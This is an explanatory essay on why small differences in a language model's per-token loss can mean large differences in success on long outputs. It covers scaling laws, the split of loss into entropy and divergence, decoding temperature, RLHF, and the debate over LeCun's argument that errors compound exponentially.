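# How small per-token errors compound over long outputs, and what a language model's loss says about finishing long tasks

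## Tokens, loss and the question of long tasks

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the beginning of a document, it computes how probable each possible next piece is. A program then generates text by repeatedly using these probabilities to pick a piece and add it to the document. Models produce answers to questions, mathematical proofs, computer programs and the actions of software agents this way. Over a long output, a tiny difference in reliability per piece could determine whether the whole output works. The loss, the number researchers most often use to compare models in training, is an average over single pieces of text and does not directly measure whether a long output comes out right.

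### From text to the next token

A token is a word or part of a word, often with a space attached. Most common English words are single tokens, while other languages tend to need more tokens per word. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), shows a German sentence of 12 words that takes 27 tokens.

Their running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. In a simplified version with four candidates, the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. Here the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

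The next token depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which here is "all". Plain sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it picks "all" 44% of the time. A common compromise is to divide the scores by a number, called the temperature, before the softmax. Jurafsky and Martin calculate that a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The network and its loss, which is normally computed at a temperature of 1, are the same in every case, so two systems with identical loss can behave quite differently.

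Suppose the program picks "all". It appends the token and runs the network again on the longer text, and the network now gives a probability of 0.77 to "the", 0.17 to "your", 0.04 to "our" and 0.02 to "of". The program keeps picking tokens this way until it picks one that marks the end. This is called autoregressive generation. From the second token on, the network's input includes its own earlier output, so an unlucky pick at the start stays in the input for every later token.

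*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that builds the prompt, processes the answer, calls external tools and keeps track of the state of the work. The harness loops through reasoning, acting and observing without a person in between. The model still generates text token by token, but some of the text in its context now comes from tools. One step, such as a single tool call, may take a handful of tokens or several thousand, so any figure "per step" needs a definition of a step.

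### The chain rule and cross-entropy loss

The probability that a model gives to a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token, where each of those is conditional on all the tokens before it. This is the chain rule of probability:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The rule is exact even when tokens depend on one another, because each factor is conditioned on all the earlier tokens.

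Cross-entropy loss is the same product on a different scale. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next, take minus its natural logarithm, and average over the tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × [ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

The loss is measured in nats, which use the natural logarithm where bits use base 2 (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A token adds nothing to the sum if the model gave it probability 1, and each halving of that probability adds 0.69 nats.

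Suppose the text continues with "all the fish". The textbook gives probabilities of 0.44 for "all" and 0.77 for "the"; the 0.90 used here for "fish" is invented. The probability of all three tokens is 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.90, or about 0.30. Their losses are 0.82, 0.26 and 0.11 nats, which add up to 1.19, so the average loss is 0.40 nats per token. Raising e to the power of −1.19 gives the 0.30 again. Some papers report perplexity, which is e to the power of the average loss per token, here about 1.49.

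Loss is averaged per token, so its value depends on how the text is cut into tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing only models that share a tokenizer. Researchers also measure loss on existing text, giving the model the correct history at every position, which is called teacher forcing. The 0.90 for "fish" is the probability after the real words "all the", even if the model would have written different words in their place.

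More than two thirds of the loss in the example comes from "all", though the model made no mistake there. Several words fit, and even a perfect predictor could not reliably pick the one the writer chose. The irreducible loss is the loss such a predictor would still have because text varies in this way. A model's excess loss is the rest of its loss.

The four-word example is small enough to compute both. Suppose that writers continue with "all", "the", "your" and "that" in the proportions 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A perfect predictor then has an average loss of 1.21 nats at this position. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 nats. Its excess loss is only 0.17 nats, although it does not predict which of the four words is likelier. For real text, nobody knows the true proportions. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out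 that a corpus alone is not enough to determine how much of a model's loss is excess, because that requires knowing the entropy of the text (its inherent unpredictability).

### Why the gap looks small

As models grow, their loss falls smoothly and by less and less. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) showed no departure from power-law trends in computing power, data or model size, though the trends have to level off eventually because language has an entropy above zero. The formula that most people now use comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the model Chinchilla:

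L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D the number of training tokens. E stands for the irreducible loss, the second term for the cost of finite size and the third for the cost of finite training. The constants in the original paper turned out to fit its data badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from one of the paper's plots and refitted the formula:

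L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The first row below uses Chinchilla's own parameter and token counts. Each of the next two rows uses ten times as many parameters and tokens as the row above, and so takes about a hundred times the computation.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss (nats per token) | Excess loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
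| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.848 | 0.030 |

A hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 4%, and the next hundredfold increase lowers it by 2%, but the excess falls by 56% both times. What one concludes therefore depends a good deal on the column one uses, and the excess is more interesting but less certain. The standard error on E is 0.03 nats, as large as the entire excess in the last row, and with the original paper's constants Chinchilla's excess is 0.23 instead of 0.16. The lower rows are also far outside the data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes the runs it was fitted to well but predicts worse the further one extrapolates in computation.

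People therefore ask whether the small remaining gap is worth closing. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) is pessimistic. It reports that exponents typically lie between 0.05 and 0.10, and at 0.10, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources. (Halving only the excess, which Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues call "reducible loss" as opposed to "irreducible loss", takes about fifty times the computation on the refitted Chinchilla formula, so it matters which loss an author means.) Their 2020 paper, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, gave an early reason to doubt such pessimism. They trained models to generate images and then fine-tuned them to classify images. Classification kept improving with model size along a power law, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had nearly flattened out. The last small reductions in loss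 evidently reflected something useful. Classifying an image is a single judgement, though, so the experiment doesn't show how those reductions affect a task of a thousand steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that if a model's economic value lies in the length of the tasks it can finish, then shrinking improvements in loss and short-test scores could be a poor guide to whether further investment pays off.

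### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The probability of one exact text is the chain-rule product, and it shrinks with length however good the model is. At a loss of 2 nats per token, a typical text of 500 tokens has a probability of about 10^−434. For a perfect predictor at the refitted Chinchilla floor, it would be about 10^−395. Neither number indicates failure, because any particular long text is improbable, just as any particular order of a shuffled deck is. This confusion appears in the discussion under the forum essay *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, where one commenter derives that long texts sampled from a model become exponentially less probable, under the true distribution of human text, than long texts by people. The essay's author accepts the derivation but denies that it settles anything, since people need each move to make sense given the ones before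 and don't need the model to reproduce a particular human sequence.

Step accuracy is the probability that one step is right, given a stated history. Sinha and colleagues use a task in which a model has a list of words, each with a whole number attached. The model receives words turn by turn and keeps a running total of their numbers. Suppose the total should be 38 but the model has it at 40, and the next word is worth 5. An answer of 45 counts as a correct step because the model added 5 correctly, even though the total should now be 43. Their task accuracy counts only runs with no mistake up to that step.

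Task success is the probability that the whole output meets its goal. In terms of exact texts, it is a sum over every output that would do:

P(success) = sum of P(x) over all acceptable outputs x

If "all the" and "all your" were both acceptable continuations of the phrase above, the probability of success would be the sum of their probabilities, 0.44 × 0.77 + 0.44 × 0.17, or about 0.41. For a proof or an essay, a huge number of texts are acceptable, and their probabilities can add up to nearly 1 even though each is negligible. The sum also includes outputs in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, which are left out if only flawless outputs are counted.

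How far apart step accuracy and task success can be is visible in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), which tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B on workflows of 4, 8 and 16 actions. With a correct history supplied before each action, the model chose the right action 42.5%, 36.9% and 35.9% of the time. Left to run by itself, it finished 10%, 0% and 0% of the workflows. (Multiplying 42.5% by itself four times gives about 3%, not 10%, so simple multiplication is already off at four steps.)

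A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of questions under a particular scoring rule. MMLU, for example, is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, on which random guessing earns 25%. A score of 60% there could mean a 60% chance on every question or near-certainty on some and guesswork on the rest, and those two models would do very differently on a task that needed twenty such answers in a row. Scores do move with loss, sometimes a lot: in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Chinchilla had a perplexity of 7.16 on a set of Wikipedia articles against 7.75 for the older model Gopher, a gap of about 0.08 nats, and scored 67.6% on MMLU against 60.0%. (The paper warns that Chinchilla, with four times the training data, may have seen more of the test text.)

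Lower pretraining loss does not always lead to better performance on later tasks, however. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) took pretrained models that differed in one training setting and fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. Models with lower pretraining loss were usually more accurate afterwards, but in three of the five groups of models, some with lower loss ended up less accurate. A perfect score on short tasks also does not guarantee success on longer ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, the small model trained on the 4-action workflows completed all of them, but it finished only 25% of the 8-action workflows and none of those with 16.

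### From a small difference to a long task

The practical problem is to estimate how differently two models with slightly different loss or step accuracy will do on a task of many steps. The best-known shortcut is the claim that errors compound exponentially with length, which Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, calls a motivation, not a theorem. Miranda also guesses that the leading laboratories used data, computing power and further training to reduce the error rate until models could manage longer tasks than users needed. In 2022 a person had to watch over nearly every step, and by 2026 runs of many steps were routine. That change is consistent with Miranda's guess, but also with models having become better at noticing and repairing their errors, and the two explanations lead to different forecasts of the effect of the next small improvement.

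The first step in estimating a model's success on long tasks from its loss is to find where the gap in loss lies, because a gap spread over harmless choices of wording can have the same average as a gap on the few tokens that settle an answer. The next is to establish when step probabilities can be multiplied, and whether a loss measured on human text still holds once the model continues its own. The scoring rule also matters, because exact-answer and multiple-choice tests distort the same underlying change in different ways, and forecasts of task success based on those tests are distorted too. Where inference from loss becomes too loose, researchers can instead count correct steps late in a run, errors and recoveries by agents, and successes at each task length. The last step is to identify what stops errors from accumulating, such as a proof checker or a test suite that rejects a bad step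 before the next one builds on it.

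## Why loss per token is not an error rate per token

Loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, so raising e to the power of minus the loss gives a number between 0 and 1. That number is not the chance of getting a token right. For Chinchilla, whose loss is 1.974 nats, it is 14%, and a model that got 86% of its tokens wrong could not write a sentence.

### Entropy plus divergence

At one position in a text, let p(w) be the proportion of writers who would continue with the word w, and q(w) the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss weights each word's loss by how often writers choose that word:

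expected loss = Σ p(w) ln(1/q(w))

Since 1/q is the same as (1/p) × (p/q), each logarithm splits in two:

expected loss = Σ p(w) ln(1/p(w)) + Σ p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w))

The first sum is the entropy of the text at that position, and it depends only on the writers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text. It is zero when the model's probabilities match the writers' and positive otherwise. Averaged over a corpus, the two sums are the irreducible loss and the excess loss. (*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* derives the split word by word, and needs a mild assumption to extend it to a corpus, for instance that each word depends only on the previous thousand or so.)

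Neither sum includes a term for correctness. Suppose eight continuations are equally good and writers use them equally often. A perfect predictor gives each a probability of 1/8 and has a loss of ln 8, or 2.08 nats. Any of the eight it picks is correct, but reading e^−loss as its accuracy would give e^−2.08, or 12.5%. The table compares this case with two others.

| Situation at one position | Loss (nats) | Excess loss (nats) | e^−loss | Chance of a wrong token |
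|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight good words, each given 1/8 | 2.08 | 0 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Eight good words, one given 0.93 and the rest 0.01 each | 4.04 | 1.96 | 1.8% | 0% |
| One right word and one wrong word, each given 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |

The last row comes from an example in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader is certain who "they" are. A model that splits its probability evenly between the councilmen and the demonstrators has a third of the loss of the perfect predictor in the first row, but it is wrong half the time. The middle row shows that excess loss is not an error rate either. That model strongly prefers some of the eight good words over others, so it predicts the writers' choices less well, but its answers are no worse.

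Computer code has many positions like the first two rows. Majumdar (2026) notes in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that many programs meet the same specification but differ in variable names, formatting or algorithm. The tokens therefore have entropy above zero, even though a programmer could be perfectly reliable. Majumdar measures the highest reliability a task allows by the share of the output's entropy that the prompt removes. For code, that share reaches 100% only if all programs that pass the tests count as the same output.

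### When the conversion works

Raising e to minus the mean loss gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the inverse of perplexity, as Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, note:

e^(−mean loss) = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

This is the chance of getting each token right if only one token is acceptable at each position, the model samples at temperature 1, and the loss is the same at every position. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses the conversion for arithmetic, where a sum has only one right string of digits.

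Converting mean loss to a per-token accuracy is exact only when every token has the same loss. If a model gives probabilities of 1 and 0.25 to the two tokens of an answer, the geometric mean is 0.5, but on average it gets 62.5% of the tokens right. The geometric mean still gives the correct probability for the whole answer, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 25%. But averaging the loss over several answers can give a success rate that is far too low. Suppose a model has no loss on one 100-token answer and 0.1 nats per token on another. It always gets the first right and almost never the second (e^−10 is 0.005%), so its success rate is about 50%. The mean loss is 0.05 nats per token, which converts to a success rate of e^−5, or 0.7%. When each question has one acceptable answer, unequal losses across answers always make the converted figure too low, because the geometric mean of unequal numbers is below their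 ordinary mean.

### Ten tokens in a thousand

Suppose that an answer has 1,000 tokens and that ten of them are decisive, meaning that getting any one of them wrong makes the answer wrong. One might be a minus sign, another the name of the file to edit. The other 990 affect only the wording. The program samples at a temperature of 1. The next section discusses how many tokens are decisive in real outputs.

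A model that gives each right decisive token a probability of 0.5 succeeds with probability 0.5^10, or 0.1%. A model that gives each one 0.99 succeeds with probability 0.99^10, or 90%. If they are equally good at everything else, their mean losses differ by

10 × (ln 0.99 − ln 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.0068 nats per token

That 0.0068 nats is less than a tenth of the 0.088 nats that, by the refitted formula, separate Chinchilla from a model with a hundred times the computation. But a model can also incur the same loss in other ways.

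| Where the model improves | Fall in mean loss (nats) | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisive tokens, each from 0.5 to 0.99 | 0.0068 | 0.1% | 90% |
| The 990 other tokens, each 0.7% more probable | 0.0068 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All 1,000 tokens, each 0.7% more probable | 0.0068 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One unusual but harmless word, from 0.001 to 0.93 | 0.0068 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The two averages alone don't show which row applies. Mean loss can even rise while the success rate improves. If the ten decisive tokens improve as in the first row while the loss on each of the other 990 rises by 0.01 nats, mean loss rises by 0.003 nats and success still goes from 0.1% to 90%.

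So a small gap in loss can hide a large difference, but the gap alone is not evidence of one. The newsletter Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* suggests, hopefully, that the last few tokens a model gets wrong may decide whether it solves a hard problem. That is the case in the first row, but somebody still has to show that real improvements look like it. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* reaches that conclusion by assuming that a model's average loss on multiple-choice questions about a text closely tracks its excess loss on the text, within a factor such as 1.1. This assumption leaves little room for an improvement that affects only wording.

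The paper proves a much weaker result without that assumption. If the excess loss at some position is ε, the model answers some two-way question about the next word wrongly with probability at most √(2ε). At a position with Chinchilla's average excess of 0.157 nats, that limit is 56%, so it doesn't guarantee that the model does better than a coin toss.

### Evidence that the average hides what matters

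Fang and colleagues computed the perplexity of nine models on a collection of government reports and compared it with the models' scores on LongBench, a set of tasks that require reading long texts. The correlation was −0.18, where −1 would mean that lower perplexity always went with higher scores. They then selected the tokens that depend on distant text, which they identified as those that were much more probable given the whole document than given only a short stretch before them. Perplexity on these tokens alone had a correlation of −0.96 with the scores. On two other long-text benchmarks, the correlations were −0.86 and −0.84 for the selected tokens. For ordinary perplexity they were 0.24 and 0.27, which is the wrong direction, though neither was statistically significant.

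In one of those benchmarks, for example, the model has to find a number in a named line of a long list and reply with a sentence that contains it. Most of the sentence repeats the question, so even a model that cannot use long documents predicts those tokens well, and only the number shows whether the model found the line.

Nine models is a small sample, and the method needs a separate strong model to choose the tokens. When each model chose its own, the measure no longer distinguished good models from bad ones. The selected tokens are also those that depend on distant text, which may not be the ones that determine whether a proof or a program is correct. But Fang and colleagues also have evidence beyond correlation. When they fine-tuned models with extra weight on such tokens, accuracy on the number-finding task rose by up to 22% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

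Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replace the average with a count of how often a response drawn from the training distribution is at least N times less probable under the model than under that distribution. In the ten-token example, suppose that the training answers always have the right decisive tokens and that the weaker model matches their wording perfectly. Every answer is then 2^10, or 1,024, times less probable under the model. The mean excess is only 0.0069 nats per token, but the model needs about a thousand attempts to have a good chance of producing a right answer. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that the divergence kept falling during training while this count could get worse. Success within N attempts followed the count better when N was large. Like excess loss, though, the count can't be measured directly on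 ordinary text.

### Confidence

Even where each position has one right token, loss depends on how confident the model is as well as on how often it is right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work this out for a model that answers two-way questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer a probability of c:

loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

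A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.9 has a loss of 0.33 nats. A model that is right 93% of the time with a confidence of 0.999 has a loss of 0.48 nats, because each of its mistakes has a loss of 6.9 nats. The second model makes fewer errors under both greedy decoding and sampling (7% against 18% for sampling), but anyone choosing by loss would pick the first.

Average loss can also make a model look more reliable on long outputs than it is. Suppose a model copies a string of 1,000 bits, giving the right bit a probability of 0.9999 at 999 positions and 0.01 at one. The mean loss is 0.005 nats, which converts to a probability of 99.5% per bit, but greedy decoding gets the copy wrong every time. Veličković and colleagues prove that such cases exist for a broad class of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. If such a model copies some endless sequence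 with certainty at every length, then for each long enough string from that sequence, there is another string, different in one bit, that the model copies wrongly with an average loss close to zero. They saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 3 4B with a row of zeros and a row of zeros ending in a one, although the results were noisy because the model tended to lose count.

*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) suggests that this matters more as models grow. It splits the loss into three parts, which it calls error-entropy, self-alignment and confidence, and measures them in 32 models. Only error-entropy fell steadily with size, and it made up a smaller share of the loss in larger models.

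### The decoding rule

The jump in success rate from 0.1% to 90% in the central example depends on sampling at a temperature of 1. Under greedy decoding it can disappear, although the loss is the same. If the right token has a probability of 0.5 at each of the ten decisive positions and several wrong tokens share the rest, the right token is the most probable one each time, so the weaker model always succeeds. If at just one of those positions the right token has a probability of 0.49 and a single wrong token has 0.51, greedy decoding always fails, even though the mean loss changes by only 0.00002 nats.

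Temperatures between 0 and 1 give results in between. With two candidates, a right token of probability p comes up at temperature T with probability

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of a correct token from 0.6 to 0.69, but reduces it to 0.31 if it started at 0.4. With ten decisive tokens, each with a 0.6 probability of being correct at a temperature of 1, the chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.6% at that temperature to 2.5% at 0.5 and 100% at 0. If each probability starts at 0.4 instead, the chance falls to zero at a temperature of 0.

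In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured this on real programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They tested four models, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Without outside sources of randomness, a model at temperature 0 either always solves a question or never does. For nearly all the questions, the success rate either started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose, or started at zero, climbed to a peak and then fell. For some questions in the second group, the peak came at a temperature just above 0, where a little randomness was enough to move the model off a wrong answer it would otherwise have given every time.

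So no single temperature is best for accuracy. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested Microsoft's Phi-4 on writing out nested expressions and recovering them. Accuracy was 35.7% at a temperature of 0, 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1. It fell most for expressions nested five deep, from 34.6% to 12.7%, while for those nested two deep it stayed between 53% and 63%. This pattern would be expected if each extra level adds chances for error.

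In long reasoning, a higher temperature can instead improve accuracy. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with its weights compressed to two bits each. Accuracy rose from 60.6% with greedy decoding to 65.0% at a temperature of 0.6, and the share of answers that fell into repetitive loops dropped from 28.8% to 18.0%. A smaller model compressed the same way stayed at 16–17% with either setting. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually recommend temperatures of 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that models solve different hard problems at different temperatures, so drawing answers at several temperatures let base models match versions trained further with reinforcement learning.

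### The text behind the figure

Researchers usually report average loss on a large mixture of text. Little of that text may resemble the task, and the average hides differences between kinds of text. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) tracked gaps in loss between kinds of text across 255 models. The gaps between academic subjects narrowed with scale, while those between regional varieties of English changed in ways that depended on population size.

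In a sharper example, Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to say whether a string of up to 16 bits has an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of the same lengths, copies with lower loss were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses. A long task can easily present the same problem, since its later steps may be unlike anything in the text used to measure loss.

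The amount of context also matters. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of 0.638 bits per byte for the base model Kimi-K2 and 0.682 for the base model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and estimates the irreducible loss at 0.593. By these figures, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about twice the excess loss of Kimi-K2, but that is not a good reason to expect twice as many errors on a long task. The losses were measured with a 512-byte context setting, which is less than a hundred words of English. The estimate of the irreducible loss is also uncertain enough that the study tries another value equal to Kimi-K2's own loss, which would leave Kimi-K2 with no excess loss.

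### Training after pretraining

People rarely use the same model whose loss appears in a scaling law, because developers usually train it further, for instance by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, found that this further training made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did.

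RLHF also tends to make models worse at predicting text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo models before and after RLHF on nine collections of text. The RLHF models had higher perplexity on web pages and even on conversations with chat assistants, the kind of text they are trained to produce. Further training on the same collections did not close the gap. When continuing their own text, the RLHF models gave their most probable token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. They resemble the model in the middle row of the first table, which puts most of its probability on one of several good words and so has a higher loss whenever a human writer chooses another.

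Fine-tuning on example answers can have a similar effect. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) explains that this training lowers the loss on the examples and can raise it on other text. Sometimes that increase does reflect lost ability.

### Questions to ask about a reported loss

Suppose that one model has a loss 0.02 nats lower than another, and someone wants to know how many fewer errors it will make. These questions are worth asking first:

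- **Which model, exactly?** If the figure belongs to a base model and people will use a later version, it describes a different set of weights.
- **What text, and how much context?** The most useful figure is the loss on correct outputs for the task itself, at full length.
- **How many tokens would have been acceptable at each position?** For digits in a sum there is one. For an essay or a program there are often several, and e^−loss is then not an accuracy.
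- **Which tokens account for the gap?** With both models' probabilities for the same correct answers, one can subtract them token by token and see how much of the 0.02 nats comes from names, signs and numbers. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) uses a related calculation for a single model and two nearly identical prompts. It divides the change in perplexity at the tokens that should matter by the total change, so that 1 means they explain all of it.
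- **What is the decoding rule?** For greedy decoding, one needs to know how often the right token comes first, which the loss does not give.
- **Is the average hiding a mixture of easy and hard answers?** It is safer to add up the loss within each answer, convert each total to a probability, and average those.

That last calculation gives the exact success rate for ten-digit sums when the answers are sampled at a temperature of 1 from the model whose loss was measured. For a program or a research report, it gives only the chance of reproducing one particular text, so running the model on a few hundred tasks and counting the failures will be more informative.

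## Multiplying step probabilities

The simplest way to estimate a model's chance of completing a task of n steps is to raise its measured per-step accuracy to the nth power. Yann LeCun based the best-known argument against language models on this calculation. Other researchers use it to argue that small improvements in accuracy matter a great deal.

### LeCun's argument

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) credits the argument to LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its familiar form comes from LeCun's slides for his opening statement in a debate at New York University on March 24, 2023. The debate was about whether a model can understand anything without senses. The philosopher Chalmers (2023) also contributed to it, in *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*.

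LeCun pictures all possible outputs as a tree that branches at every token. Inside it is a smaller tree of correct answers. Let e be the probability that any one token leaves the smaller tree. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

This probability falls exponentially as n grows. In a thread reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun adds that training can reduce e but can't eliminate the problem, and that a solution would need models that are fluent without being autoregressive. A year later, in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he told a Harvard audience that the problem was not fixable "without a major redesign".

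The table applies the formula to steps of any kind.

| Step accuracy | Success over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps | Steps at which success reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 6,931 |

### The horizon formula

The last column answers the question in reverse: how long can a task be before success drops to some level s? With step accuracy p, the horizon H satisfies pᴴ = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

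H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When the error rate e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69/e. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. For example, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% extends the horizon from 69 steps to 138.

Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon by the same factor for every model. The 90% horizon is 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 69 times shorter. A model with a step accuracy of 0.999 can do 693 steps at a 50% success rate, about 105 at 90%, and 10 at 99%.

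For a fixed number of steps, halving the per-step error rate raises the success rate to about its square root. Over 1,000 steps, reducing the error rate from 0.1% to 0.05% raises the success rate from 37% to 61%. Reducing it from 1% to 0.5% raises the success rate from 0.004% to 0.7%, so the model still fails more than 99% of the time.

Sinha and colleagues use this formula to make the optimistic case. Suppose a model's 50% horizon starts at one step and doubles every few months. The step accuracy it needs is 50% at the start, then 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. The gain per doubling shrinks from 21 points to 1, so someone who watched only the accuracy might well conclude that progress was ending, even though the horizon had grown to 64 steps and was still doubling.

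A commenter quoted in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* is unimpressed by the same arithmetic, since halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat but would "merely" double the length of coherent text. The two sides agree about the mathematics. LeCun holds the error rate fixed and lets the length grow without limit, so the probability of success goes to zero, while Sinha and colleagues let the error rate fall and ask what length becomes achievable.

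Which view is more useful depends on the output length someone needs and on how much computation it takes to halve the error rate. If error rates fell in proportion to excess loss, which is not guaranteed, the refitted Chinchilla formula implies that doubling the horizon through pretraining alone would take about fifty times the computation.

### What is certain and what is assumed

If an output succeeds only when no step fails, the chain rule gives its chance of success exactly:

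P(success) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Here hₜ is the hazard rate at step t, the chance of failing there given no earlier failure. Miranda notes that replacing this product with (1 − e)ⁿ requires assuming that the error probability is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that independence is "a very strong assumption".

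Independence matters because people usually measure average accuracy over all runs, which is different from the hazard rate. A model that misreads its instructions in 1% of runs and then gets every step wrong, but otherwise never errs, has 99% accuracy at each step. It succeeds in 99% of 100-step runs, whereas multiplying the step probabilities gives 37%. If each 100-step run instead contains exactly one error, average accuracy is still 99%, but the model never succeeds.

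Without assuming independence, an error rate of e at each of n steps implies only that the probability of success is between 1 − ne (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − e. For 100 steps at 99%, this range is 0 to 99%, which is too wide to be useful. For 1,000 steps at 99.99%, it is 90% to 99.99%, and multiplying the step probabilities gives 90.5%, close to the worst case. So when the expected number of errors in a run is well below one, assuming independence can't make the forecast much too optimistic. Clustered errors may also be why the small model in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* finished 10% of its four-action workflows when multiplication predicted 3%.

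One form of dependence gets a lot of attention: an error stays in the context and makes later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple model of it. If a step with an error-free history fails with probability q, and c is the strength of the effect of earlier errors, then the failure rate at step t is about

q × (1 + c)^(t−1)

The paper offers this as an intuition and doesn't fit values to it. With invented values of 0.1% for q and 1% for c, the failure rate grows from 0.1% at the first step to 0.27% at the hundredth. The chance of a run without errors is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%, because such a run has an error-free history at every step. Multiplying the accuracies that correspond to the growing failure rates gives 84%, which is too low. Errors that cause more errors make the failed runs worse and harder to repair, but they don't change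 the number of flawless runs.

How far an error spreads probably depends on the kind of text. Majumdar argues that code is more robust than poetry, because most dependencies in code are between nearby tokens, while rhyme, tone and metaphor connect the whole poem. Measurements on five collections of text give this some support, but they cover stretches of only 32 tokens, which are too short to show how a wrong assumption in one function can break a program a thousand lines later.

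The assumption of no recovery is less clear, because it depends on what "leaving the tree of correct answers" means. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 3 is 41 and corrects this to 51 a line later. If the tree contains only flawless answers, the model left it at "41", and the formula counts a usable answer as a failure. If the tree contains every beginning that could still lead to a usable answer, the model never left it, and recovery after leaving is impossible by definition. But then hardly any mistake takes the model out of the tree before the output ends, since a correction can follow almost any mistake.

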